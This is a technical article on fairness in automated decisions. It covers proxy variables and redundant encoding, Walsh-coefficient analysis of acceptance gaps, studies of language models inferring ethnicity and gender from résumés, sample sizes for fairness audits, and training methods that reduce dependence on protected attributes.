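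In the truth table, sex and name are unrelated, and the rule accepts half of the rows for each sex. The coefficient c({1}) and the influence of sex are both zero, so the rule satisfies the condition restricted to protected inputs. But among the actual applicants, it accepts 90% of men and 10% of women.

The population coefficients b(S) account for the difference. Apart from b(∅) = 1, the only nonzero one is b({1,2}) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Hence E[f·x1] = c({1}) + 0.8·c({2}), and because the sexes are equally common,

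gap = 2c({1}) + 1.6c({2})

The formula still holds if the lender records other features, as long as these are independent fair coins. Testing only c({1}) misses the second term, which is 80 points here. Correlation immunity of order 1 would rule out this lender's rule because it also requires c({2}) = 0, but it would forbid any correlation between the decision and income too.

The uniform test can also reject a rule that satisfies parity. Consider a rule with these acceptance rates:

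| | Man's name | Woman's name | Average over the truth table | Rate among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 55% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| Women | 95% | 45% | 70% | 50% |

This rule favours men's names and uses sex to cancel the effect. In this population, a rule that favours men's names can satisfy parity only if c({1}) is not zero.

### A protected attribute outside the inputs

Lenders more often leave out the protected attribute. We write A for this attribute, which takes the values +1 and −1, and g(x) for the average of A among people with features x. If men are coded as +1 and make up 80% of the people in a row of the truth table, g is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on that row. We assume the inputs are uniformly distributed and write g(S) for the Walsh coefficients of g.

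The rule gives everyone in a row the same decision, so replacing A by its average in each row doesn't change the average of f·A. This means that E[f·A] = E[f·g]. Expanding both f and g and averaging leaves only the products of matching terms, which gives Σ c(S)·g(S) over all sets S. The term for the empty set is c(∅)·g(∅) = E[f]·E[A], and subtracting it leaves

covariance of f and A = Σ_{S≠∅} c(S)·g(S)

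When the two groups are equally large, the acceptance gap is twice this covariance.

A set of features therefore contributes to the gap only if the rule and the attribute both have a nonzero coefficient on it. In a rule of order m, c(S) is zero for every set of 1 to m features. If g(S) is zero for every larger set, every term in the sum is zero and the rule satisfies parity. For example, if the share of men is 50%, and x1 and x2 each raise or lower it by 10 points, then g = 0.2x1 + 0.2x2 and any rule of order 1 satisfies parity. One such rule accepts people when x1 and x2 match. It accepts one group that is 70% men and one that is 30% men, so half of the people it accepts are men.

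The guarantee can fail when the attribute depends on larger combinations. Let A be the majority of three features, and let the rule accept when the product of the three is −1:

| Features equal to +1 | Number of rows | A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | reject |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | accept |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | accept |

The rule is 2-resilient, so its decision is independent of every feature and every pair of features, but it accepts 75% of one group and 25% of the other. The formula gives the same result. Coded as +1 and −1, the majority is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, so g({1,2,3}) = −1/2. The rule is 1/2 − x1x2x3/2, so c({1,2,3}) is also −1/2. The covariance is therefore 1/4, and the gap is 50 points.

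No rule of order 2 on these features can do worse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the squared coefficients of f on nonempty sets add up to at most 1/4, a rule of order m has

|gap| ≤ √( Σ_{|S|>m} g(S)² )

when the two groups are equally large. For the majority of three and m = 2, the bound is √(1/4), or 50 points. For the majority of five and m = 4, it is 37.5 points, and the parity of the five features reaches it.

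Terms in the sum can also cancel. If high incomes are more common among men and long tenancies are more common among women by the same margin, a lender that gives both the same weight can use two proxies for sex and still have no gap.

### Proxies that are independent within each group

The assumption of uniform inputs fits proxies poorly because it makes the features independent, and two features that each follow sex closely will usually be correlated with each other. In a simple alternative model, the two groups are equally large, the features are independent within each group, and each has the same correlation r with A. A feature then agrees with A for a share (1 + r)/2 of each group, which is 90% when r = 0.8 and 70% when r = 0.4. Any two features have a correlation of r².

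In the group with A = a, each feature has an average of r·a. Independence within the group means that these averages multiply, so the average of χ_S is (r·a)^|S|, and the group's acceptance rate is the sum of c(S)·(r·a)^|S| over all sets S. If S has an even number of features, its term is the same for both groups. If the number is odd, the two terms have opposite signs. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

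gap = 2 · Σ_{|S| odd} c(S)·r^|S|

For the parity of three features, c({1,2,3}) = 1/2 and the gap is r³. With r = 0.8, the rule accepts 75.6% of one group and 24.4% of the other. With r = 0.4, the rates are 53.2% and 46.8%. The table gives the gap for this rule and some others:

| Rule | Order of immunity | Gap when r = 0.8 | Gap when r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept on one feature | 0 | 80 points | 40 points |
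| Majority of three | 0 | 94.4 points | 56.8 points |
| Parity of three | 2 | 51.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Parity of four | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity of five | 4 | 32.8 points | 1.0 point |
| Vote of five parities, each of three features | 2 | 80.5 points | 12.0 points |

A higher order helps most when the proxies are weak, because each extra feature in a set multiplies the set's contribution by r. At r = 0.4, the parity of five features has almost no gap. At r = 0.8, a parity rule with an odd number of features needs at least 15 to bring the gap below 5 points.

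The parity of four has no gap for a different reason. In this model the groups are mirror images, and reversing all four answers leaves the decision unchanged. That protection disappears if the proxies are more accurate for one group than for the other.

High order is also less protective when there are many proxies, as the last row of the table shows. The rule in that row divides 15 features into five sets of three, calculates the parity of each set, and accepts if at least three of the five parities are +1. Its coefficients are nonzero only on the empty set and on unions of whole triples, so it has order 2. But each parity is a weak proxy, and the majority vote combines them into a stronger one. With 101 triples and r = 0.4, the gap is about 48 points, compared with 6.4 points for a single triple. An auditor can therefore rely on a higher order only if the proxies are few as well as weak.

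### Redundant encoding

The usual name for this problem, redundant encodings, comes from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who use it for cases where "membership in a protected class happens to be encoded in other data". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adopts the term and gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans without recording skin colour.

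*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains why removing the protected attribute may achieve nothing. Most datasets contain many features that are slightly correlated with it. For example, when the chapter was written, visitors to pinterest.com in the United States were somewhat more likely to be women. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many similar clues. If 101 features each agree with sex for 60% of people, and are independent within each sex, a majority vote of the features predicts sex correctly 98% of the time.

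If a developer removes an attribute that a model uses, retraining can produce essentially the same function from the features that redundantly encode it. Suppose a lender trains a model on old decisions that accepted all men and no women. If the lender removes sex from the inputs, a model that learns the majority vote of 101 features will still accept 98% of men and 2% of women, reducing the gap from 100 percentage points to 96.

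Removing the proxies as well would often discard useful information. Barocas and Selbst note that features with a legitimate bearing on the decision can also be reliable proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of length of credit history, which could help a lender predict repayment but also reveal an applicant's age. Sharma works at the lender Upstart, though the views are his own.

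Sharma also discusses simple proxies, which are single features linked to the attribute, and complex proxies, which are sets of features linked to it together. In the previous section's example, the protected feature equals the XOR of two other features. Those two form a complex proxy, and an auditor who tests features one at a time can miss it.

### How predictability limits the gap

The acceptance gap has an exact connection to how well someone can guess the attribute. Suppose an observer guesses that everyone a lender accepts is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman. The balanced error rate of this guess is the average of two shares: the men who were rejected and the women who were accepted. Therefore

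gap = 1 − 2 · (balanced error rate)

where the gap is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use this connection to certify a whole dataset. If no method of guessing sex from the lender's features has a balanced error rate below 45%, no rule that uses those features can have a gap of more than 10 points.

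They also convert the four-fifths rule into an error rate. A lender that accepts a share β of women fails the rule only if it accepts more than 1.25β of men. The gap between the two rates is then more than β/4, so guessing an applicant's sex from the lender's decision has a balanced error rate below 1/2 − β/8. This threshold is 45% for a lender that accepts 40% of women and 48.75% for one that accepts 10%. In the second case, a guesser only slightly better than chance is enough to prevent certification.

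The certificate depends on the auditor having found the best way to guess the protected attribute. Feldman and colleagues point out that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive. Improvements in machine learning that let a lender's model use subtle proxies also help an auditor detect them.

Correlation, like mutual information, measures average dependence, so it can miss proxies that reveal the attribute of only a few people. Suppose 2% of women and no men belong to a women's professional association. If the sexes are equally common, the correlation between membership and sex is only 0.1. If a lender rejects the members and accepts everyone else, the acceptance rates for men and women differ by 2 percentage points, yet every person it rejects is a woman. In a similar case, Amazon abandoned a résumé screening system that had learned to penalise terms and experiences more common among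 women.

Sharma therefore measures a feature by the Bayes factor of its most revealing value or range of values, which is how many times more common that value is inside the group than outside it. A fixed cutoff on the share of people with the value who belong to the group would treat groups unequally. To reach a share of 95%, a value must be 19 times more common inside the group than outside it if the group is half the population, but 614 times more common if the group is 3%. A fixed cutoff on the Bayes factor requires the same strength of evidence for every group.

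### Predictability in standard datasets

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict a protected attribute from all the other features in several datasets. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

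The AUC also gives a lower bound on the largest acceptance gap the features make possible. If every cutoff on the guessing score produced a gap of at most j, the AUC could be at most 1 − (1 − j)²/2. Some cutoff must therefore produce a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)), the value in the last column.

| Data | Attribute guessed | AUC | Gap that some rule must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Gender | 0.935 | 64 points |
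| COMPAS (reoffending) | Ethnicity | 0.694 | 22 points |
| Folktables (employment) | Ethnicity | 0.682 | 20 points |
| German (credit risk) | Age over 25 | 0.794 | 36 points |
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Gender | 0.998 | 94 points |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | Light or dark skin | 0.895 | 54 points |

These gaps are for a rule designed to separate the groups. A rule trained to predict income or disease will usually have a smaller gap, because it uses the same features for another purpose.

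### Names and addresses

Redlining, in which a lender or insurer treats neighbourhoods differently, is the classic case of an address acting as a proxy. Lee and colleagues use it to explain why leaving ethnicity out of a model doesn't prevent discrimination.

US lenders also deliberately use names and addresses to estimate race. They seldom have records of applicants' race, so they check for disparities with methods such as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with a location. A later version adds the first name. The calculation resembles the model in which proxies are independent within each group. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population. An applicant's surname is five times as common inside the group as outside it, and group members are four times as likely as others to live in the applicant's area. Together, the surname and location raise the odds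 of membership from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%. A first name that is three times as common in the group raises the probability to 87%.

Sharma notes that such estimates of the attribute pull the measured share of group members in any region towards the overall share, so a true proxy can look weaker than it is. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a decision can be independent of the best guess of an attribute and still depend on the attribute itself.

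For example, a lender might serve four equally large neighbourhoods where 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of residents belong to a protected group. The best guess from neighbourhood alone is that everyone in the first two belongs to the group and everyone in the other two does not. If the lender accepts everyone from the first and third neighbourhoods and no one else, it accepts half of the people in each guessed group, but 65% of the protected group's actual members and 35% of everyone else.

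### Medical images

A chest X-ray has no column for sex or race, but a model can recover both. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) examines three image encoders, models that turn an X-ray into a list of numbers for other models to use. On CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, those numbers predicted patients' demographics with the following AUCs:

| Encoder | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
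| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The encoders represented the patient's sex linearly, so a weighted sum of their output numbers is enough to extract it. A hospital that built a diagnostic model on one of these encoders would unintentionally give the model a close proxy for the patient's sex.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) recounts earlier findings that models can predict self-reported race from several types of scan, including for patients outside the original data, even when human observers cannot identify the relevant features. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also predict patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

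*An investigation into the causes of race bias* examines where magnetic resonance images of the heart carry information about race. A classifier predicted whether patients were Black or White from single images with very high accuracy, relying most on regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy remained high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. Much of the proxy information was therefore in parts of the image that a model of the heart does not need.

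Encoding an attribute is different from causing harm with it. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* also tested whether patients with more strongly encoded demographics were more vulnerable to privacy leakage. On CheXpert, all 72 associations were equivalent to zero, with partial correlations of at most 0.035. On a second dataset, a few associations were larger, but stronger encoding went with less leakage. The result concerns privacy, so it does not rule out acceptance gaps, but it shows that an AUC for an attribute is a poor guide to which patients are at risk.

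### Text read by language models

Employers who want to judge applicants without regard to sex or ethnicity often remove names from résumés. This applies unawareness to text, and several studies from 2026 test how much information about these attributes remains.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs advertised in Singapore. They made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. Qualifications stayed the same, and no résumé contained a name. They asked language models to infer each applicant's ethnicity and gender, and scored the answers by F1. This measure combines the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 on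 ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 on gender.

The two attributes reached the models by different routes. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the languages an applicant listed were enough to raise the ethnicity score from 0.130 to about 0.97. Gender emerged gradually as the researchers added information:

| Information in the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None of the added markers | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
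| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.980 |

Deleting the language field might not hide an applicant's ethnicity, because other fields also held ethnic cues, such as volunteering at a mosque. Every résumé in this test that contained those cues also listed languages, so the test does not show how much the cues reveal on their own. There is also no single field to delete to hide gender. But an ordinary résumé probably reveals less than the ones in this experiment, because Tan and colleagues chose their markers from common stereotypes, and human volunteers who saw all the markers identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly.

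Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether language models can still infer an applicant's background when language differences are removed. Their 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney all listed English as the only language, and the text differed only in a section on interests and community activities. Nine models with publicly available weights recovered the intended ethnic or cultural background in 75.7% of cases. Every model was always right when the cues were explicit, but success with faint cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model. The faint-cue results are the better guide to résumés that applicants have tried to make neutral.

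A language model can also introduce a proxy that was not in the applicant's information. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names. They asked several models to write a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations, so any difference between men's and women's résumés had to come from the name. They then deleted the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral forms, and trained a simple classifier on the frequencies of the remaining words.

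| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

Much of the gender signal came from the choice between near-synonyms. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral German word for a specialist, more often in résumés with women's names. In résumés with men's names, GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*, which the researchers had merged into one neutral form, and Gemini preferred *Profi*. The applicants had the same qualifications and had written none of these words. These are small, older models, and the pattern may be specific to German, but removing names after a model has written the résumé is too late to remove this signal.

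Whether screening models act on such proxies is less certain. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models ranked résumés with Chinese and Caucasian markers above those with Malay and Indian markers, and the order was fairly consistent across models. When the models compared a marked résumé with a neutral one, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points, or 7.2 when the models had to explain their choice.

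Chen and Xiao found no comparable effect. The scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. When models had to choose between two résumés, one calculation gave a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first, and the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. Most of the models also shortlisted every candidate, which made a difference in shortlisting rates unlikely. Together, the experiments show that models can infer a protected attribute from proxies, but the effect on hiring depends on the model, the markers and how the employer asks for a decision.

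### What removing the attribute achieves

Removing an attribute from a large set of features may have almost no effect. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained pairs of models on tabular data, with and without a protected attribute, and compared their accuracy and acceptance gaps. The protected attributes were sex and race in US census data, and gender and citizenship in Swiss records of jobseekers.

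Removing the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1% and sometimes raised it. The acceptance gap fell by 15% to 80%. It fell most for sex, but only about 20% for race in the US data, so most of that gap remained. The logistic regression that predicted income with sex as an input had produced a gap well above the actual difference between men and women in the data, because a small penalty can move many people across a cutoff.

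Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss data to reconstruct a proposed Austrian system for allocating job training. The Austrian model gave women a lower score and would have denied expensive training to jobseekers with the poorest prospects. In the reconstruction, a model built from decision trees put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that category. Removing gender as an input changed the figures to 6.1% and 4.5%, reducing the gap from 4.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The AUC for predicting employment fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

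Unawareness therefore narrowed the gap in these datasets more than redundant encoding would lead one to expect, because the other features did not replace the attribute perfectly, but it did not produce parity. The size of the remaining gap depends on how strong the proxies are and on whether using them helps the model predict the training labels.

Ceccon and colleagues tested that combination. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, as a prejudiced record-keeper might, and then trained models without the protected attribute. Using unaltered test data, they measured the gap between groups in the share of truly favourable cases that the models identified correctly.

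| Data | AUC for the attribute | Gap with no labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.935 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| NIH, gender | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.694 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

With strong proxies, the models learned to reproduce the prejudice against a group even though the inputs did not record who belonged to it. With weak proxies, they could not separate the groups well enough to do so, and the altered labels reduced correct identifications in both groups. The changes for COMPAS and Folktables were not statistically significant. When Ceccon and colleagues removed, one by one, the features most correlated with the protected attribute, the altered labels widened the gap less, particularly in the Adult data,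 where the proxies had been strongest.

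## Testing and enforcing the condition on a real population

To test whether a lender's decisions satisfy parity among its real applicants, an auditor has to estimate acceptance rates from a limited number of records, so the smallest groups are the hardest to check. A lender that fails the audit must choose among training methods that remove different kinds of dependence, and nearly all of them require data on the protected attribute.

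### An audit step by step

The auditor starts by choosing the protected attributes and the order m, the largest number of attributes to combine. They then calculate the acceptance rate of every group that these combinations define. From the rates they calculate the contrast K(T) described earlier for each set T of 1 to m attributes. For a single attribute, this is half the acceptance gap. Finally, they compare each contrast with its standard error,

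SE(T) = (1/2^t) · √( Σ_a r_a(1 − r_a)/n_a )

where t is the number of attributes in T, r_a is the acceptance rate of group a, and n_a is the number of applicants in it.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,500 | 50% |
| White women | 4,500 | 46% |
| Black men | 500 | 44% |
| Black women | 500 | 36% |

With white and male coded as +1, the three contrasts are:

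| Contrast | Estimate | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.0 points | 0.8 points | 4.9 |
| Sex | 2.2 points | 0.5 points | 4.4 |
| Race and sex together | −1.0 points | 0.8 points | −1.2 |

For three tests, a cutoff of about 2.4 on the size of the ratio keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The ratios for the race and sex gaps are well above that cutoff. Black women's rate is 4 points lower than it would be if the effects of race and sex added up, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 70,000 applicants with the same mix of groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

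### The number of tests and the size of the sample

Ten yes-or-no attributes have 10 contrasts for single attributes, 45 for pairs and 120 for triples, so an audit at order 3 involves 175 tests. With each test at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair rule would produce about nine false alarms on average. Dividing the 5% among the tests avoids this by raising the cutoff for the ratio from 1.96 to 3.63.

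The number of applicants needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. If the groups are equally large and acceptance rates are near 50%, the standard error of every contrast is 1/(2√N) for N applicants, however many attributes it combines, because each contrast uses all the applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a contrast of 2.5 percentage points, which for a single attribute means a gap of 5 points, an auditor needs about 3,100 applicants with one test and 8,000 with 175.

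Small groups cost much more. When the attributes are independent, each attribute that a share s of applicants have multiplies the required sample by 1/(4s(1 − s)). For the same contrast of 2.5 points and 175 tests, the numbers are:

| Attributes in the contrast | Share with each attribute | Smallest group | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 50% | equal groups | 8,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 22,000 |
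| 2 | 10% | 1% | 62,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 171,000 |

The auditor should also check each group's rate, because a contrast dilutes one group's disadvantage by averaging over many groups. If one of eight equally large groups has a rate 10 points below the others, each of the seven contrasts moves by only 1.25 points. Detecting that gap against a known rate of 50% takes about 200 of the group's members, even without correcting for multiple tests. If the group makes up 0.1% of applicants, the auditor needs about 200,000 applicants to find that many.

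Actual audits often fall well short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026) audited clinical risk models across 78 groups of patients. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured black patients, had 30. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 308 people and 18 with 30.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size and overall rejection rate, the smallest share of rejections that would be evidence of a disadvantage. In a simple binomial model, a lender that rejects half of all applicants will reject all four members of a group by chance 6.25% of the time, so no outcome for a group of four can be significant at the 5% level. If the lender rejects 80% of applicants, a group needs at least 14 members before any outcome can be significant.

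*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment that planted a disparity of 0.15 in a group and counted how often the paper's test certified it. The test did so in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group with no certified disparity as unresolved rather than fairly treated. If an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses, how the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what the organisation is known to have done.

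### Auditing as a learning problem

With ten protected attributes, a computer can check all 59,048 groups defined by combinations of their values. With 50 attributes there are about 7 × 10^23 groups, so the auditor needs a way to find unfairly treated groups without listing them all.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, an easier version of the agnostic learning described earlier. If some function in a given class predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, the learner only has to find one that also beats a coin toss, though perhaps by less. In an audit, the examples are people's protected attributes, the labels are the lender's decisions, and the functions are the groups.

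The connection is simplest for a lender that accepts half of all applicants. Suppose a group makes up a share α of applicants and has an acceptance rate of 1/2 + β. The acceptance rate for everyone else must then be 1/2 − αβ/(1 − α). Someone who guesses that the lender accepts exactly the members of this group is right with probability

α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)(1/2 + αβ/(1 − α)) = 1/2 + 2αβ

The product αβ is the size-weighted gap in Kearns and colleagues' definition of subgroup fairness. Membership in a group with a large weighted gap therefore predicts the decisions well, and a good predictor identifies such a group. For the classifier that accepts black men and white women, black men have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, so guessing that it accepts only black men is right 75% of the time.

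The theorem covers rules that accept half of all people. If a learner can find a predictor with an advantage of γ − ε over a coin toss whenever one with an advantage of γ exists, an auditor can use it to find a group with a weighted gap of at least (γ − ε)/2 whenever some group has a weighted gap of γ. Conversely, an auditor that can find a weighted gap of γ/2 − ε whenever one of γ/2 exists provides a learner that finds a predictor with an advantage of γ/2 − ε whenever one with an advantage of γ exists.

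Weak agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes, so by the theorem, auditing is hard for them too. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are populations in which no efficient algorithm can always find the violations among groups defined by combinations of attributes, or among groups defined by a cutoff on a weighted score.

The difficulty is the computation rather than the amount of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 73,000 records are enough to estimate the share of applicants who are in the group and accepted, for all 59,048 groups at once, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of attributes from 10 to 20 raises the number of groups to 3.5 billion but the number of records needed to only about 128,000.

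The theorem is also useful in practice, because common learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) used linear regression to search for groups with unusual false positive rates in four datasets with 3 to 18 protected features each. Classifiers trained to equalise false positive rates for each attribute separately often still had substantial violations in subgroups.

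An auditor who finds a group this way should confirm the gap on records not used in the search, since the worst of thousands of groups will look bad partly by chance. If the search finds nothing, the regression may still have missed a violation.

### The Active Fourier Auditor

An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs has a more powerful search method. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* describes a tool based on the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds all of a function's large Walsh coefficients without calculating the rest.

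The algorithm starts with all 2^n sets of inputs in one bucket. It splits the bucket into the sets that contain the first input and those that do not, estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each half, and discards any half whose sum is too small to contain a large coefficient. It then splits the surviving buckets on the second input, and so on until each bucket holds a single set. With decisions coded as +1 and −1, the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. If the auditor wants every coefficient of size 0.1 or more, a bucket needs a sum of at least 0.01 to survive, so at most 100 buckets can survive each round. With 50 inputs, the search needs at most 10,000 estimates to cover about 10^15 coefficients.

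In the standard version, the auditor estimates a bucket's sum by running the model on pairs of rows that share values on the inputs not yet split and have independent random values on the others. Records of past applicants will contain few such pairs, so this method requires direct access to the model.

The tool estimates a model's properties from these coefficients. One could instead build a copy of the model and audit the copy, but the paper proves that this can magnify errors. The error in the estimated acceptance gap can be as large as the share of people the copy and the model classify differently, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If they disagree on 1% of people and the smaller group makes up 10% of the population, the estimated gap can be wrong by 10 percentage points.

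The paper's formula for the acceptance gap, however, is incorrect as printed. It gives the gap as a root X of

α(1 − α)X² − h(∅)(1 − 2α)X − Σ_{S∋A} h(S)² − (1 − h(∅)²)/2 = 0

where α is the share of people with x_A = +1 and h(S) is the coefficient of the ±1-coded decision on S. For the XOR of two fair inputs, α = 1/2, h(∅) = 0, and the coefficient on the pair has size 1. The equation becomes X²/4 = 3/2, so the gap would be about 2.45, or 245 percentage points. The actual gap is zero.

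The derivation is wrong partly because the sum in its formula is the influence of the attribute, which is 1 for XOR. It should be the probability that two people drawn separately, one from each group, get different decisions, which is 1/2. Correcting only the other terms would still give a gap of 100 points.

The paper's example expansion of XOR, 0.5 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.5x1x2, is also wrong. It equals 1 when both inputs are +1 and −1 when both are −1, but XOR is 0 in both cases. The correct expansion is 0.5 − 0.5x1x2. The paper's result for uniform inputs does hold. The size of the gap is the size of the coefficient on the protected attribute, or 2c({i}) when decisions are coded as 0 and 1.

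In the paper's experiments, the tool estimated the acceptance gap of a logistic regression on COMPAS with an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.077 for uniform random sampling. It had the smaller error in all nine combinations of dataset and model, though the errors were close for a random forest on drug-use data (0.120 and 0.127). The results for two of the three models are identical on COMPAS and on a dataset of student grades, which suggests a copying mistake. Because of this and the faulty formula, an auditor should reproduce the results before relying on the tool.

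The theoretical advantage is also smaller than it seems. The paper's bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the acceptance gap to within ε grows as 1/ε², the same rate as comparing random samples from the two groups. The paper claims a better rate of 1/ε for robustness and individual fairness, but the proof treats all products of one observation from each of two samples as independent. Products that share an observation are not independent, and the error of their average generally shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the sample size. An auditor can measure the gap for one known attribute by counting acceptances in each group. The search for large coefficients is more useful for finding interactions that nobody thought to test.

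### Training methods and the dependence they remove

If the audit finds a gap, a lender can retrain its model with a constraint or penalty on dependence between the model's output and the protected attributes. Some of these methods remove only correlation with each attribute, while others aim for independence from all the attributes jointly.

Zafar and colleagues add a fairness constraint to training that limits the covariance between the protected attribute and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. If the attribute is sex, zero covariance means that men and women have the same average distance, but their acceptance rates can still differ. For example, suppose half of men have a distance of 3 and half have −1, all women have 1, and the lender accepts applicants with positive distances. The average is 1 for both sexes, but the lender accepts half of the men and all of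 the women.

Requiring zero covariance between the decision and each yes-or-no attribute guarantees parity for each one, but still allows the decision to depend on the XOR of race and sex. The designer can prevent this by also requiring zero covariance between the decision and the product of the two. For ten attributes at order 3, this means the same 175 conditions as in the audit.

Maximal correlation, a stronger measure of dependence, is the highest correlation that any transformations of two variables can produce, and it is zero only if they are independent. Lee and colleagues point out that the fairness method based on it handles only one protected attribute. If applied to race and sex separately, the method would also miss the XOR, although maximal correlation can be computed with the four combinations of race and sex as the values of a single attribute.

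Distance covariance, which Lee and colleagues use for their own penalty, is also zero only under independence. They test two versions. Joint distance covariance also penalises associations among the protected attributes. The model cannot change these associations, so the penalty may never reach zero, and a strong penalty can make training unstable. The other version joins the protected attributes into one list and measures only the model's dependence on that list.

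On COMPAS, with sex, ethnicity and age protected, the second version reduced the Sobol index of the protected attributes, which is the share of variance in predictions that lies between groups, from 25% to 9%. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2%, or to 64.6% with joint distance covariance. Statistical tests still rejected independence, as Lee and colleagues expected, because they had chosen a moderate penalty to preserve accuracy. Some disparities also remained among the youngest and oldest defendants, for whom there were few data. The training data included only 71 people over 65.

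The penalty did better on insurance claims, where the protected attributes were sex and region and the model used neither as an input. The share of variance between groups fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, while the prediction error, measured by Poisson deviance, rose by less than 1%.

In adversarial training, the lender trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's output or internal representation, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. Any dependence the adversary did not detect remains. If one adversary predicts race and another predicts sex, neither will get any information from the XOR classifier's decisions, but an adversary that predicts the combination of race and sex would succeed.

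The subgroup algorithm of Kearns and colleagues is loosely similar, with an auditor and a learner taking turns. The auditor looks for the group with the worst violation, and the learner adjusts the classifier to balance its errors against the violations found so far. On the four datasets, the algorithm greatly reduced subgroup violations with a small loss of accuracy. These results are for the training data, so they do not show how well parity would hold for new applicants.

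| Method | What it removes if it succeeds | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between score and each attribute | Differences in average score | Gaps at the cutoff, and all intersectional gaps |
| Covariance between decision and every product of up to m attributes | Gaps for groups defined by up to m attributes | Gaps for larger intersections |
| Maximal correlation with one attribute | All dependence on that attribute | Intersectional gaps |
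| Distance covariance with all attributes jointly | All dependence on the attributes | None |
| Adversarial training | Dependence the adversary can detect | Dependence a better adversary could detect |
| Subgroup algorithm | Large weighted gaps the auditor can find | Gaps in very small groups and in groups the auditor misses |

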